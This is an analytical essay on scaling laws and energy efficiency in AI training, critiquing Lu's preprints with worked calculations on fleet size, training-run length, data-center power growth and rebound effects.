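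To follow the scaling law, even that organization would have to enlarge its model as compute grows. Under the refitted law, a model with 70 billion parameters can't get below a loss of 1.90, however much text it processes, because its limited size adds 0.08 to the floor. If parameters and training tokens grow by the same factor, 3,086 times the compute means about 56 times as many of each. Llama 3 405B's 15.6 trillion tokens would become almost 870 trillion.

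The equation therefore requires a model that grows without losing the benefit of its earlier training, and enough suitable text to train it.

### How errors in γ grow

An error in γ compounds the same way efficiency does. If an estimate of γ is too high by δ doublings a year, predicted efficiency after t years is too high by a factor of 2^(δt).

The estimates for chips provide a realistic example, since they range from 26% a year (0.33 doublings) for the sample of 47 GPUs to 52% (0.60 doublings) in EPRI's optimistic scenario. Here is what each implies with Lu's original κ of 0.048:

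| | 26% a year | 52% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency after 5 years | 3.2× | 8.1× |
| Efficiency after 10 years | 10× | 66× |
| Relative loss after 5 years | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Years to R = 0.68 | 28 | 17 |

The two efficiency forecasts differ by a factor of 2.6 after five years and 6.5 after ten. The loss forecasts differ by less than 3% after five years, because a small exponent turns a large difference in compute into a small difference in loss. The small exponent also makes the loss fall slowly, so a small difference in loss corresponds to years of progress. This makes the date of reaching the target loss very uncertain, and the two rates give dates 11 years apart.

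Lu writes that small differences in γ "drastically alter the trajectory." They drastically change when a developer reaches a given loss, but they have much less effect on the loss in a given year.

Mixing up different kinds of efficiency causes far larger errors. Chips that improve by 40% a year become 5.4 times as efficient in five years. If algorithms also improve by 3× a year, effective compute per joule grows about 1,300-fold over the same period, which is 243 times the gain from chips alone. Anyone who uses that combined rate as γ also has to use the κ of the reference recipe.

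### Testing the equation

Neither of Lu's preprints compares the equation with observed losses, and no one else appears to have tested it. Support for the equation therefore comes indirectly, from evidence for scaling laws and for past growth in efficiency.

Fitting the curve to a series of losses would be a weak test. The long-run rate at which loss falls depends on κ × γ, so a κ of 0.048 with a γ of 2 gives the same yearly fall as a κ of 0.178 with a γ of 0.54. A fit that assumed constant power would also overestimate γ if power were growing. If the true γ were 0.5 and power grew 2.2× a year, the fit would give a γ of about 1.6.

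A convincing test would measure γ and κ separately. Researchers would need the energy use and logical compute of successive models to calculate γ, and a set of smaller training runs with the same recipe to estimate κ and the floor. They could then predict the loss of a later, much larger model and compare it with its measured loss on the same text. Developers rarely publish the energy figures, and they change their training data and tokenizers between generations, so probably only a company with internal data or an open project like Olmo could run this test.

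## Planning hardware purchases and training runs over several years

Because efficiency gains compound, a developer that starts late or with few chips can sometimes catch up with one that bought a large cluster early. Developers can use the relative-loss equation to time these choices and to compare buying chips with improving efficiency. A similar calculation shows when to start a training run and how long it should last.

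### Lu's turtle and hare

Lu illustrates the choice between chips and efficiency with two imaginary organizations. The "turtle" has 10,000 GPUs and a γ of 3, while the "hare" has 150,000 GPUs and a γ of 2. Each trains for a year, which sets its starting loss. Lu reports that each then needs about five more years to reach a loss of 0.68 nats per token.

A γ of 3 means eightfold growth a year, not the tripling that Lu mentions, with which the turtle would need 9.5 years.

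The hare's starting loss is also wrong. Lu's baseline is a fleet of 100,000 GPUs with a loss of 1.0, so a fleet F times as large should start at F^(−κ). With κ = 0.048, this gives 1.12 for the turtle, which matches Lu's figure, but 0.98 for the hare instead of Lu's 0.95. Starting at 0.95 would take about 290,000 GPUs. With the correct starting loss, the turtle needs 5.3 years and the hare 5.7.

Here are the years needed after the first year of training, for three fleets and four values of γ:

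| Fleet | Starting loss | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs | 1.12 | 26.8 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 GPUs | 1.00 | 20.1 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 150,000 GPUs | 0.98 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

A simple rule explains the differences between the rows. Let M be the compute needed to reach the target, as a multiple of what the fleet delivers in its first year. When M is large, the relative-loss equation gives

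t ≈ log₂(M × γ ln 2) / γ

A fleet one-tenth the size delivers a tenth as much compute in its first year, so M is ten times as large. This adds a delay of log₂(10)/γ years, or about 3.3/γ. The delay is 6.6 years at γ = 0.5 and 1.1 years at γ = 3. A fleet smaller by a factor of F adds a delay of log₂(F)/γ years.

This rule is more reliable than the dates themselves, because it contains neither the scaling exponent nor the target loss.

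At the same γ, the hare always finishes 3.9/γ years before the turtle. The turtle wins only because Lu gives it a higher γ. To tie with a hare at γ = 2, the turtle needs a γ of about 2.76. The additional 0.76 doublings a year are almost twice what better chips contribute in total.

The turtle also has the worse model, with a higher loss, for most of the race, until its total compute overtakes the hare's about 4.5 years after the first year of training. A company that has to sell its models might not survive that long. But the turtle uses only about a sixteenth as much energy by the time it reaches the target. Lu's comparison leaves out the cost of the research that produces the higher γ, so it can't show which strategy is cheaper.

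Lu suggests DeepSeek-V3, with about 2,000 GPUs, as a real example of the turtle's approach, and a developer like Llama 3 405B's, with perhaps 30,000, as an example of the hare's. But these are single models, and γ is a rate of change. DeepSeek-V3 shows that its developer had reached high efficiency by late 2024, not that it was improving faster than Meta. In the fleet-size rule, a one-off efficiency gain has the same effect as a larger fleet. DeepSeek-V3 took 11 to 14 times less hardware time than a similarly capable Llama model, so its 2,000 GPUs were equivalent to 22,000 to 28,000, nearly as many as the hare's.

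### Whether a small fleet can improve as fast

In Lu's scenarios, fleet size and γ are separate choices, but developers need chips to find out which ideas improve efficiency. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how many by cataloguing 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adding up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper.

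About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, for example, a method for spreading training across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

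However, the requirements are growing. The number of operations used rose 2.5× a year among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, and the speed of the hardware used rose 2.1× a year across the catalogue. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A turtle with 10,000 GPUs could still do this research but could run far fewer large experiments at once than the hare. Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale.

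Developers also share ideas. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and even that count may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. A hare can copy whatever a turtle publishes, so it is hard for the turtle to keep a higher γ for five years.

Experiments use chips that could otherwise be used for training, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to final training runs. By the fleet-size rule, having only a tenth of the fleet available for training delays reaching a given target by 3.3/γ years. To avoid this delay in reaching Lu's target, an organization with 100,000 GPUs and a γ of 2 would have to raise γ to about 2.6.

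*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew by a factor of close to 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared across developers contributed a factor of 7.5. It also finds that developer-specific technology can change the compute needed to reach a given capability by up to 61×. A gap that large would more than offset the turtle's 15-fold smaller fleet, but it is the extreme case, and the largest effects of technical progress appear below the frontier. An efficient developer with few chips therefore has a good chance of matching existing models cheaply, but a poor chance of staying in the lead.

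Leading companies use both strategies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Lu acknowledges in the 2026 preprint that part of the improvement may come from larger clusters or more power.

### Starting now or waiting

Suppose a developer must finish a model by a fixed date T, has a fixed amount of power and can't replace its chips during the run. Starting earlier gives more training time, but with less efficient chips. If the run lasts L years, the compute it delivers is proportional to

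L × 2^(γ(T − L))

Making the run slightly longer increases the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/L and reduces the second at a rate of γ ln 2. Compute is highest when the two rates are equal, which gives

L = 1/(γ ln 2) ≈ 1.44/γ years

The last column of this table compares a 100-day run, a typical length for a frontier model, with a run of the best length that ends on the same date:

| γ | Best run length | Compute from a 100-day run, as a share of the best |
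|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.6 years | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 years | 23% |
| 1 | 17 months | 43% |
| 2 | 8.7 months | 71% |
| 3 | 5.8 months | 88% |

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues made a version of this argument in December 1999, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They asked when astronomers with a fixed budget should buy a computer to finish a fixed amount of work as early as possible. Assuming that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, they found that any calculation that would take less than 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months should start immediately. For a longer one, it is faster to wait until a new computer could do it in 26 months. For example, a job of 41.2 months finishes 3.25 months sooner if the astronomers wait a year before buying the computer. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

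The same reasoning applies to Lu's main example, which needs 3,086 times the compute that 100,000 GPUs deliver in a year. At γ = 0.5, an organization that starts from nothing and upgrades continuously finishes in 20.1 years. One that waits 20.1 years, then buys its chips and trains for 2.9 years, finishes only 2.9 years later and uses about a seventh of the energy, because continuous upgrading delivers most of its compute in the last few years.

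Waiting works only if someone else keeps improving the technology. An astronomer could rely on the computer industry, but a frontier developer produces some of the improvement itself. Progress may also slow. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation, repeats the waiting argument with the same 26-month constant and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

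### Epoch AI's limit on run length

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied this argument to AI. They measured compute per dollar instead of per joule, and assumed smooth, predictable progress and a developer that buys its chips. For algorithmic progress, they used Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in seven years. They found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or 0.41 times a year, which is about the same rate as energy efficiency.

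| What improves over time | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets, adding chips during the run | 3.6 years |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms, adding chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Growing budgets are a reason to delay a training run only if the developer can't add chips after it starts. If the developer can add chips, it can spend later funding on the same run, and the limit returns to 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten the limit even then, because the calculation assumes that the developer fixes its training recipe at the start.

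(The article's introduction and conclusion still mention limits of under 3 months and 2.5 months. These are probably left over from before a correction in 2023, since the shortest limit its formulas give is 6.5 months.)

Epoch AI has since updated the estimate, with algorithmic progress now faster at 3× a year and hardware improving 1.35× a year. Together these give 2.02 doublings a year and a limit of 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). This is almost the same as the table's result for γ = 2, but the 2.02 includes algorithmic progress, which Lu's measure of efficiency leaves out. A developer that used the chip rate alone would conclude that a 3.6-year run was sensible, and would finish with a model trained by badly outdated methods.

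### How long training runs last

Published run lengths are well below these limits. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at 15 days, GPT-4 at 95, Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 100, Llama 3.1 405B at 89 and Grok 3 at 90. Falcon-180B took 180 days, the longest run that EPRI found among recent large models. Two runs in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI Five at 296 days and DreamerV3 at 272, exceeded 8.6 months. Both learned to play games and used far less compute than current frontier models.

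Growth rates for run length depend on which models the sample includes:

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, excluding fine-tuned ones (Epoch AI) | since 2010 | 20% |
| Notable models (EPRI) | since 2010 | 26% |
| Five largest language models at each date (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 40% |
| Ten largest models at each date (EPRI) | since 2018 | about 50% |

If frontier training runs keep getting 40% longer each year, Epoch AI expects them to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. EPRI expects growth to slow to 10–20% a year. At that rate, run lengths would rise from 100 days to between 160 and 250 days after five years, with the upper end just under the limit.

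Growth in the length of training runs may already have slowed by 2025. GPT-4 and Grok 3 came out almost two years apart and took about the same time to train, although Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute. According to EPRI, Grok 3 may have taken 120 days, but even then run length would have grown only about 13% a year. Few developers disclose run lengths, so this is weak evidence.

Runs are shorter than the limit, but developers may not choose their length this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a 2023 project by a student whom Epoch AI mentored, tested the theory on 95 training runs. If developers were weighing longer training against waiting for better chips, they would use new chips, and longer runs would tend to have older ones. But the average run used a GPU that had been out for 2.54 years, which roughly halved its compute per dollar, and a run's length had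 no clear relationship to the price-performance of its chips. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, also said they didn't plan runs this way because progress was too hard to predict.

In reply, a member of Epoch AI's team defended the limit as an upper bound, but agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the disadvantages of releasing later. It is reasonable to use the theory as an upper bound. It can explain why nobody plans a three-year run, but not why a run lasts 90 days instead of 150.

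The theory also omits the value of the chips after the run. A developer can use them for its next model or rent them out, so buying a large cluster for a short run wastes less money than the calculation implies. If developers could rent any number of chips and training could use them all efficiently, the best plan would be to wait until the last moment and rent an enormous cluster. In practice, communication between chips limits how much a developer can shorten a run.

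### Upgrades that come in steps

Lu uses a smooth curve for convenience but acknowledges that real improvements may come in jumps. The difference matters for a purchasing plan because an installed chip doesn't become more efficient.

Suppose a site has constant power and replaces all its chips every two years, and the efficiency of new chips doubles over the same period. If the site delivers 1 unit of compute a year at first, it delivers 2 units in the first two years, 4 in the next two and 8 in the last two, for a total of 14 over six years. If the site's efficiency instead rose continuously, doubling every two years, the total would be (2³ − 1)/(0.5 ln 2) ≈ 20.2 units.

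| Replacement schedule | Compute over six years | Share of the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.0 | 30% |
| Every three years | 11.5 | 57% |
| Every two years | 14.0 | 69% |
| Every year | 16.9 | 84% |
| Continuously | 20.2 | 100% |

With a fixed replacement schedule, the shortfall doesn't compound. A site that replaces its chips every two years has 69% of the smooth total at the end of every cycle, about a year behind the curve. Replacing chips every year would recover about half of the shortfall, but the site would have to buy six sets of chips instead of three, and manufacturers may not have a better chip to sell each year.

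Because hardware improves in steps, waiting doesn't always help. New chips arrive every one to two years, so for most 100-day runs, a short delay would not give the developer better hardware. Epoch AI doesn't expect these jumps to change its limit on run length substantially, and a rough check supports this. Most of the incentive to wait comes from algorithmic progress, which at 3× a year would give a limit of 10.9 months even if chips didn't improve at all, compared with 8.6 months when they do.

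When a developer is planning a particular training run, the date of the next chip matters more than the average trend. If a job would take N days on current chips and new chips would run it s times as fast, waiting finishes the job sooner only if the new chips are running within N × (1 − 1/s) days. The B200 is 1.59 times as efficient as the H100, so a developer with a fixed power supply and a 100-day job on H100s would have finished sooner by waiting only if it could have had B200s running within 37 days. With enough power to replace every H100 with a B200, the run would be 2.27 times as fast, and the limit would be 56 days.

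## Whether continued scaling requires repeated efficiency doublings

A developer can wait for better chips or methods only if someone keeps improving them. In the 2026 preprint, Lu goes further and argues that AI scaling can't continue without such improvement. Written out as steps, the argument is:

1. Training loss falls as a power law in logical compute.
2. The exponent is small, so each equal percentage cut in loss multiplies the compute required.
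3. Time × power can't keep multiplying.
4. Training efficiency must therefore keep doubling.

The conclusion follows from the accounting identity. If energy stops growing and compute has to grow, efficiency has to grow too. The weak point is step 3, which Lu assumes without argument. Lu even allows that larger clusters or higher power budgets may supply part of the improvement. In the abstract, Lu calls repeated doublings "not optional", but in the body of the preprint Lu claims only that sustained progress is "much easier" with them.

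### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

The argument is based on pre-training, where the evidence for a power law is strongest. Lu suggests that similar laws may hold for reinforcement learning and for the compute a model uses while answering, but acknowledges that researchers haven't agreed on a formula for either. The lack of an agreed formula matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training.

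Researchers usually judge reinforcement learning by a model's score on a set of problems instead of its loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes an S-shaped curve for this score:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain is achieved, and B sets the steepness. When C is much larger than C_mid, the formula simplifies to approximately A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. This is a power law with a ceiling instead of a floor, so the two forms agree at high compute.

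They disagree at lower compute, where developers have to make their predictions. A power law fitted to one run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the score would eventually reach 1.0, but the score levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the fit excluded data below about 30,000 GPU-hours.

Efficiency doublings help less as a model nears the ceiling of its training method. If B is 1, going from 50% to 90% of the possible gain takes 9 times the compute, and going from 90% to 99% takes 11 times as much again. After that, further doublings add almost nothing, and the developer needs a training method with a higher ceiling.

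Other researchers use a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to the score. That can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%, but developers with limited compute may never get near the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both formulas and finds they describe the data almost equally well, with an average R² above 0.99. Predictions up to twice the compute used in the fit were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. These predictions cover only one doubling, so they provide little evidence about repeated doublings.

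Forethought reproduces OpenAI's chart of how o1, an early reasoning model, performs with more compute at answer time. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students rises roughly in a straight line as compute increases on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain again requires multiplying the compute, but unlike in training, the larger amount is needed for every answer. Whether developers can supply it depends on how efficiently chips run finished models, which Lu's measure of training efficiency leaves out.

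Lu's argument works for any rule under which equal gains take equal multiples of compute, including the straight-line rule, so it doesn't depend on a power law. It fails only near a ceiling, where more compute stops helping.

### Whether scaling is inefficient

The compute needed for a given gain depends heavily on the scaling exponent. With the refitted 2022 scaling law (κ = 0.178), cutting the loss above the floor by 10% takes 1.8 times the compute. With Lu's exponent of 0.063, it takes 5.3 times the compute. If power stayed constant and efficiency doubled 0.49 times a year, as it does for leading chips, the compute available for a run of fixed length would grow 1.8-fold in 1.7 years and 5.3-fold in 4.9 years.

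By Lu's formula, the energy burden grows as fast as compute when efficiency is constant, and faster only if efficiency falls. Lu nevertheless adds that the burden grows even faster than compute when efficiency fails to keep up.

The philosopher Toby Ord goes much further in arguing against scaling in his Forethought essay, *The Scaling Paradox*. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 scaling law, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of data as the 11th. Ord notes that computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in methods they consider practical. He adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the previous model, an increase from which people would normally expect a visible improvement.

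The usual reply is that small reductions in loss have brought large gains in ability, which Ord accepts. Under the 2020 scaling law, 70 times the compute lowers loss by only 19%, yet GPT-3's output was clearly better than GPT-2's.

His exponent of 20 also depends on how he defines accuracy. In his main example, a million times as much compute lowers the loss from 6 to 3. That doubles accuracy by his definition, but it raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct token 20-fold, from 0.25% to 5%. Neither his accuracy measure nor this probability measures how useful the model is.

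Evidence of a model's usefulness is harder to connect to its loss. According to Bengio and colleagues, by early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. But part of that gain came from post-training and from using more compute at answer time, so it doesn't show how much more useful a lower pre-training loss makes a model.

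Ord is right that loss responds very weakly to compute, as step 2 requires. He doesn't claim that this makes scaling a bad investment, and his argument doesn't show that it does. He suggests that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality, in which case each model could earn enough to pay for the next until power, chips or data ran out. A developer in that position could keep buying more energy without needing efficiency to double on any particular schedule.

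### How much further power can grow

So far, power has contributed half or somewhat more of the growth in frontier training compute, and efficiency has contributed much less. Epoch AI's records of the largest data center suggest that this pattern is continuing. Its figures are for IT power, the capacity available to chips and other computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Date | Site | IT power |
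|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| November 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

The November figure comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In September, Epoch AI used the six records set since mid-2024 to estimate that the record was doubling every 10 months, with a 90% interval of 8 to 13 months.

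The computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, according to a separate analysis by Epoch AI. That is 1.71 doublings a year, compared with 1.20 for power. The difference of 0.51 doublings a year is roughly how fast computing capacity per megawatt has grown, and it is close to the 0.49 for leading chips. The match is partly luck, because the uncertainty in power growth alone means the difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. On the central estimates, more power accounts for 70% of the growth in the largest sites' computing capacity.

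Epoch AI and EPRI forecast in 2025 that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, up from a little over 100 MW at the time. That increase is five to seven doublings of power. Over the same five years, chip efficiency would double only about 2.4 times if it improved at 0.49 doublings a year.

Power at planned sites is set to grow more slowly than the recent trend. The three record-setting sites due in 2028 are planned to have about half the power that the trend predicts. Epoch AI also fitted a separate line to the planned sites and found growth of 1.5× a year, down from 2.3×. It considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, since it rests on five unfinished sites.

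Even at the slower rate of 1.5× a year, the largest site would grow from 2,263 MW in May 2028 to about 6.5 GW by the end of 2030, which would be enough for the forecast. That assumes a developer uses the whole site for one run, which is far from certain. Three companies use Colossus 2, for example. But a run doesn't have to fit on one site, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses.

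Step 3 is therefore probably false for the next few years, but it has to become true eventually. Epoch AI estimates that 50 GW is nearly 5% of US generating capacity, so the total is just over 1,000 GW. If the largest site kept doubling every 10 months from its current 1 GW, it would need all of that capacity in a little over eight years. Longer training runs can't replace that growth in power, because extending them from 100 days to the 8.6-month limit would add only 1.4 doublings in total.

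### Supply and cost

Growth could stop well before it reaches a physical limit. Epoch AI and EPRI didn't model the obstacles to supplying power in any detail in their forecast, and they warn that its upper end may not be feasible. *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026), by Uptime Institute, a company that advises data-center operators, lists power availability, supply chains, local opposition and new legislation as growing problems. Uptime nevertheless counted 84 new proposals for sites of more than 100 MW in the first half of 2026. Proposals are easy to announce, so they show what companies want to build more than what they will be able to power.

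Money may run out before electricity does. Summaries of research in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* include these findings:

- In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.
- Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%.
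- A case study of Anthropic concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

These findings are compatible, since a company can spend more than it earns for some years by borrowing or raising money from investors. But five more doublings would bring the investment share to 45% of GDP, so spending can't keep doubling for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

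### Algorithmic progress as another route

If power stopped growing, algorithmic progress would still let a developer improve its models with the same energy, even without more efficient chips.

Combining the growth rates used earlier gives a rough idea of how much each source matters. The table starts from compute growing 4× a year and algorithms improving 3× a year, then removes one or more sources of growth:

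| What stops improving | Doublings of effective compute per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.58 | 12× |
| Chip efficiency | 3.09 | 8.5× |
| Power | 2.40 | 5.3× |
| Power and run length | 2.07 | 4.2× |
| Power, run length and algorithms | 0.49 | 1.4× |

The second row fits poorly with Lu's argument. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, effective compute could still grow more than eightfold a year for as long as companies could find the power. In the fourth row, energy per run is constant and effective compute still quadruples every year, with algorithmic progress accounting for three quarters of the doublings.

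The real figures would probably be lower, because the table treats the sources as independent. Some algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run, so they would slow if compute growth slowed. Developers also need compute to test new ideas.

Ord considers algorithmic progress less important because it only lowers the constant in the scaling law, so even after a threefold improvement, the compute required still grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This is true of many improvements, but not all. In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers have a steeper scaling curve than the LSTMs they replaced. Ord also thinks a new design might someday scale far better, and cites the human mind, which learns without an internet's worth of text, as evidence that this is possible.

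The preprint lists algorithms alongside hardware and systems, so Lu could reply that "efficiency" was meant to include them. Under that broader definition, the conclusion is hard to dispute but uninformative. When energy is fixed, progress can come only from getting more out of each joule, so almost any technical improvement would count as an efficiency gain.

### Whether efficiency reduces energy use

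Lu treats efficiency as a substitute for more energy, but efficiency also makes computing cheaper, so people may use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. When the extra computing uses more energy than the efficiency saves, total energy use rises. This is the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

Whether doubling efficiency raises or lowers total energy use depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage increase in use for each 1% fall in price. If prices fall in proportion to energy per operation, doubling efficiency multiplies total energy use by 2^(ε − 1). *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites estimates of ε for cloud computing that range from 0.5 to 1.2. Energy use would fall by 29% at the low end of that range and rise by 15% at the high end. Electricity is only part of the price of computing,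 so demand would respond less to an energy saving alone.

The best data for language models come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They estimated an elasticity just above one from daily price differences between companies that host the same model. Some of the extra sales must have come from customers switching between hosts, which doesn't increase total use, so the elasticity of the whole market is probably lower. Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is little room for a Jevons effect in the short run, though they couldn't fully rule out that demand was influencing prices.

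Over longer periods, customers seem to behave differently. The price of using a GPT-4-level model fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price paid per token stayed roughly the same because customers moved to more capable models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a related mechanism, in which companies design AI agents to use more tokens for each task when tokens are cheap. A daily price comparison can't detect either effect.

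The simulation of US electricity use by Kim and colleagues doesn't test rebound, because they held efficiency constant in the runs that varied price elasticity, so customers had no efficiency gain to respond to. Changing the elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 in those runs altered electricity use by no more than 5%. Their finding that income growth matters far more than prices may still be right.

For training, the relevant customers are the developers. Each year, chips have become about 40% more efficient, while the power used for frontier runs has more than doubled. A strong rebound could explain this pattern, but so could plans to expand that developers would have followed anyway. In either case, energy use has kept growing despite the efficiency gains, so developers can't rely on those gains to postpone the limit in step 3.

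### A forecast, a condition or a target

Lu's claim could mean that efficiency will keep doubling. This is likely for chips, since Epoch AI expects the current trend to continue, at about one doubling every two to three years. But a need for efficiency doesn't guarantee that engineers will achieve it, and scaling could slow down instead. Lu's two examples of progress faster than Moore's law, from image recognition and the price of using language models, don't measure training operations per joule.

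Lu also calls Moore's law a "coordination device", so repeated doublings could be read as a target for the industry. Chipmakers could all count transistors, and they broadly agreed on the pace. AI developers lack both a shared measure and an agreed pace. They rarely publish power figures, the efficiency of a sparse model depends on which parameters are counted, and Lu's two example rates, 0.75 and 4.1 doublings a year, differ by a factor of more than five. An efficiency target might still be useful, and an energy benchmark with a fixed task would be a sensible start, but there is no sign yet that the industry plans around such a target.

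The evidence best supports a third reading: scaling will eventually become unaffordable unless developers get more computation from each joule. This is a weaker claim than the one in the title of Lu's preprint, because it applies only once power and budgets stop growing quickly, which may not happen before 2030. If energy per run stayed constant, compute could keep growing 4× a year only if efficiency doubled twice a year, about four times as fast as chips improve now. Developers would have to get most of their progress from better algorithms or accept slower progress.
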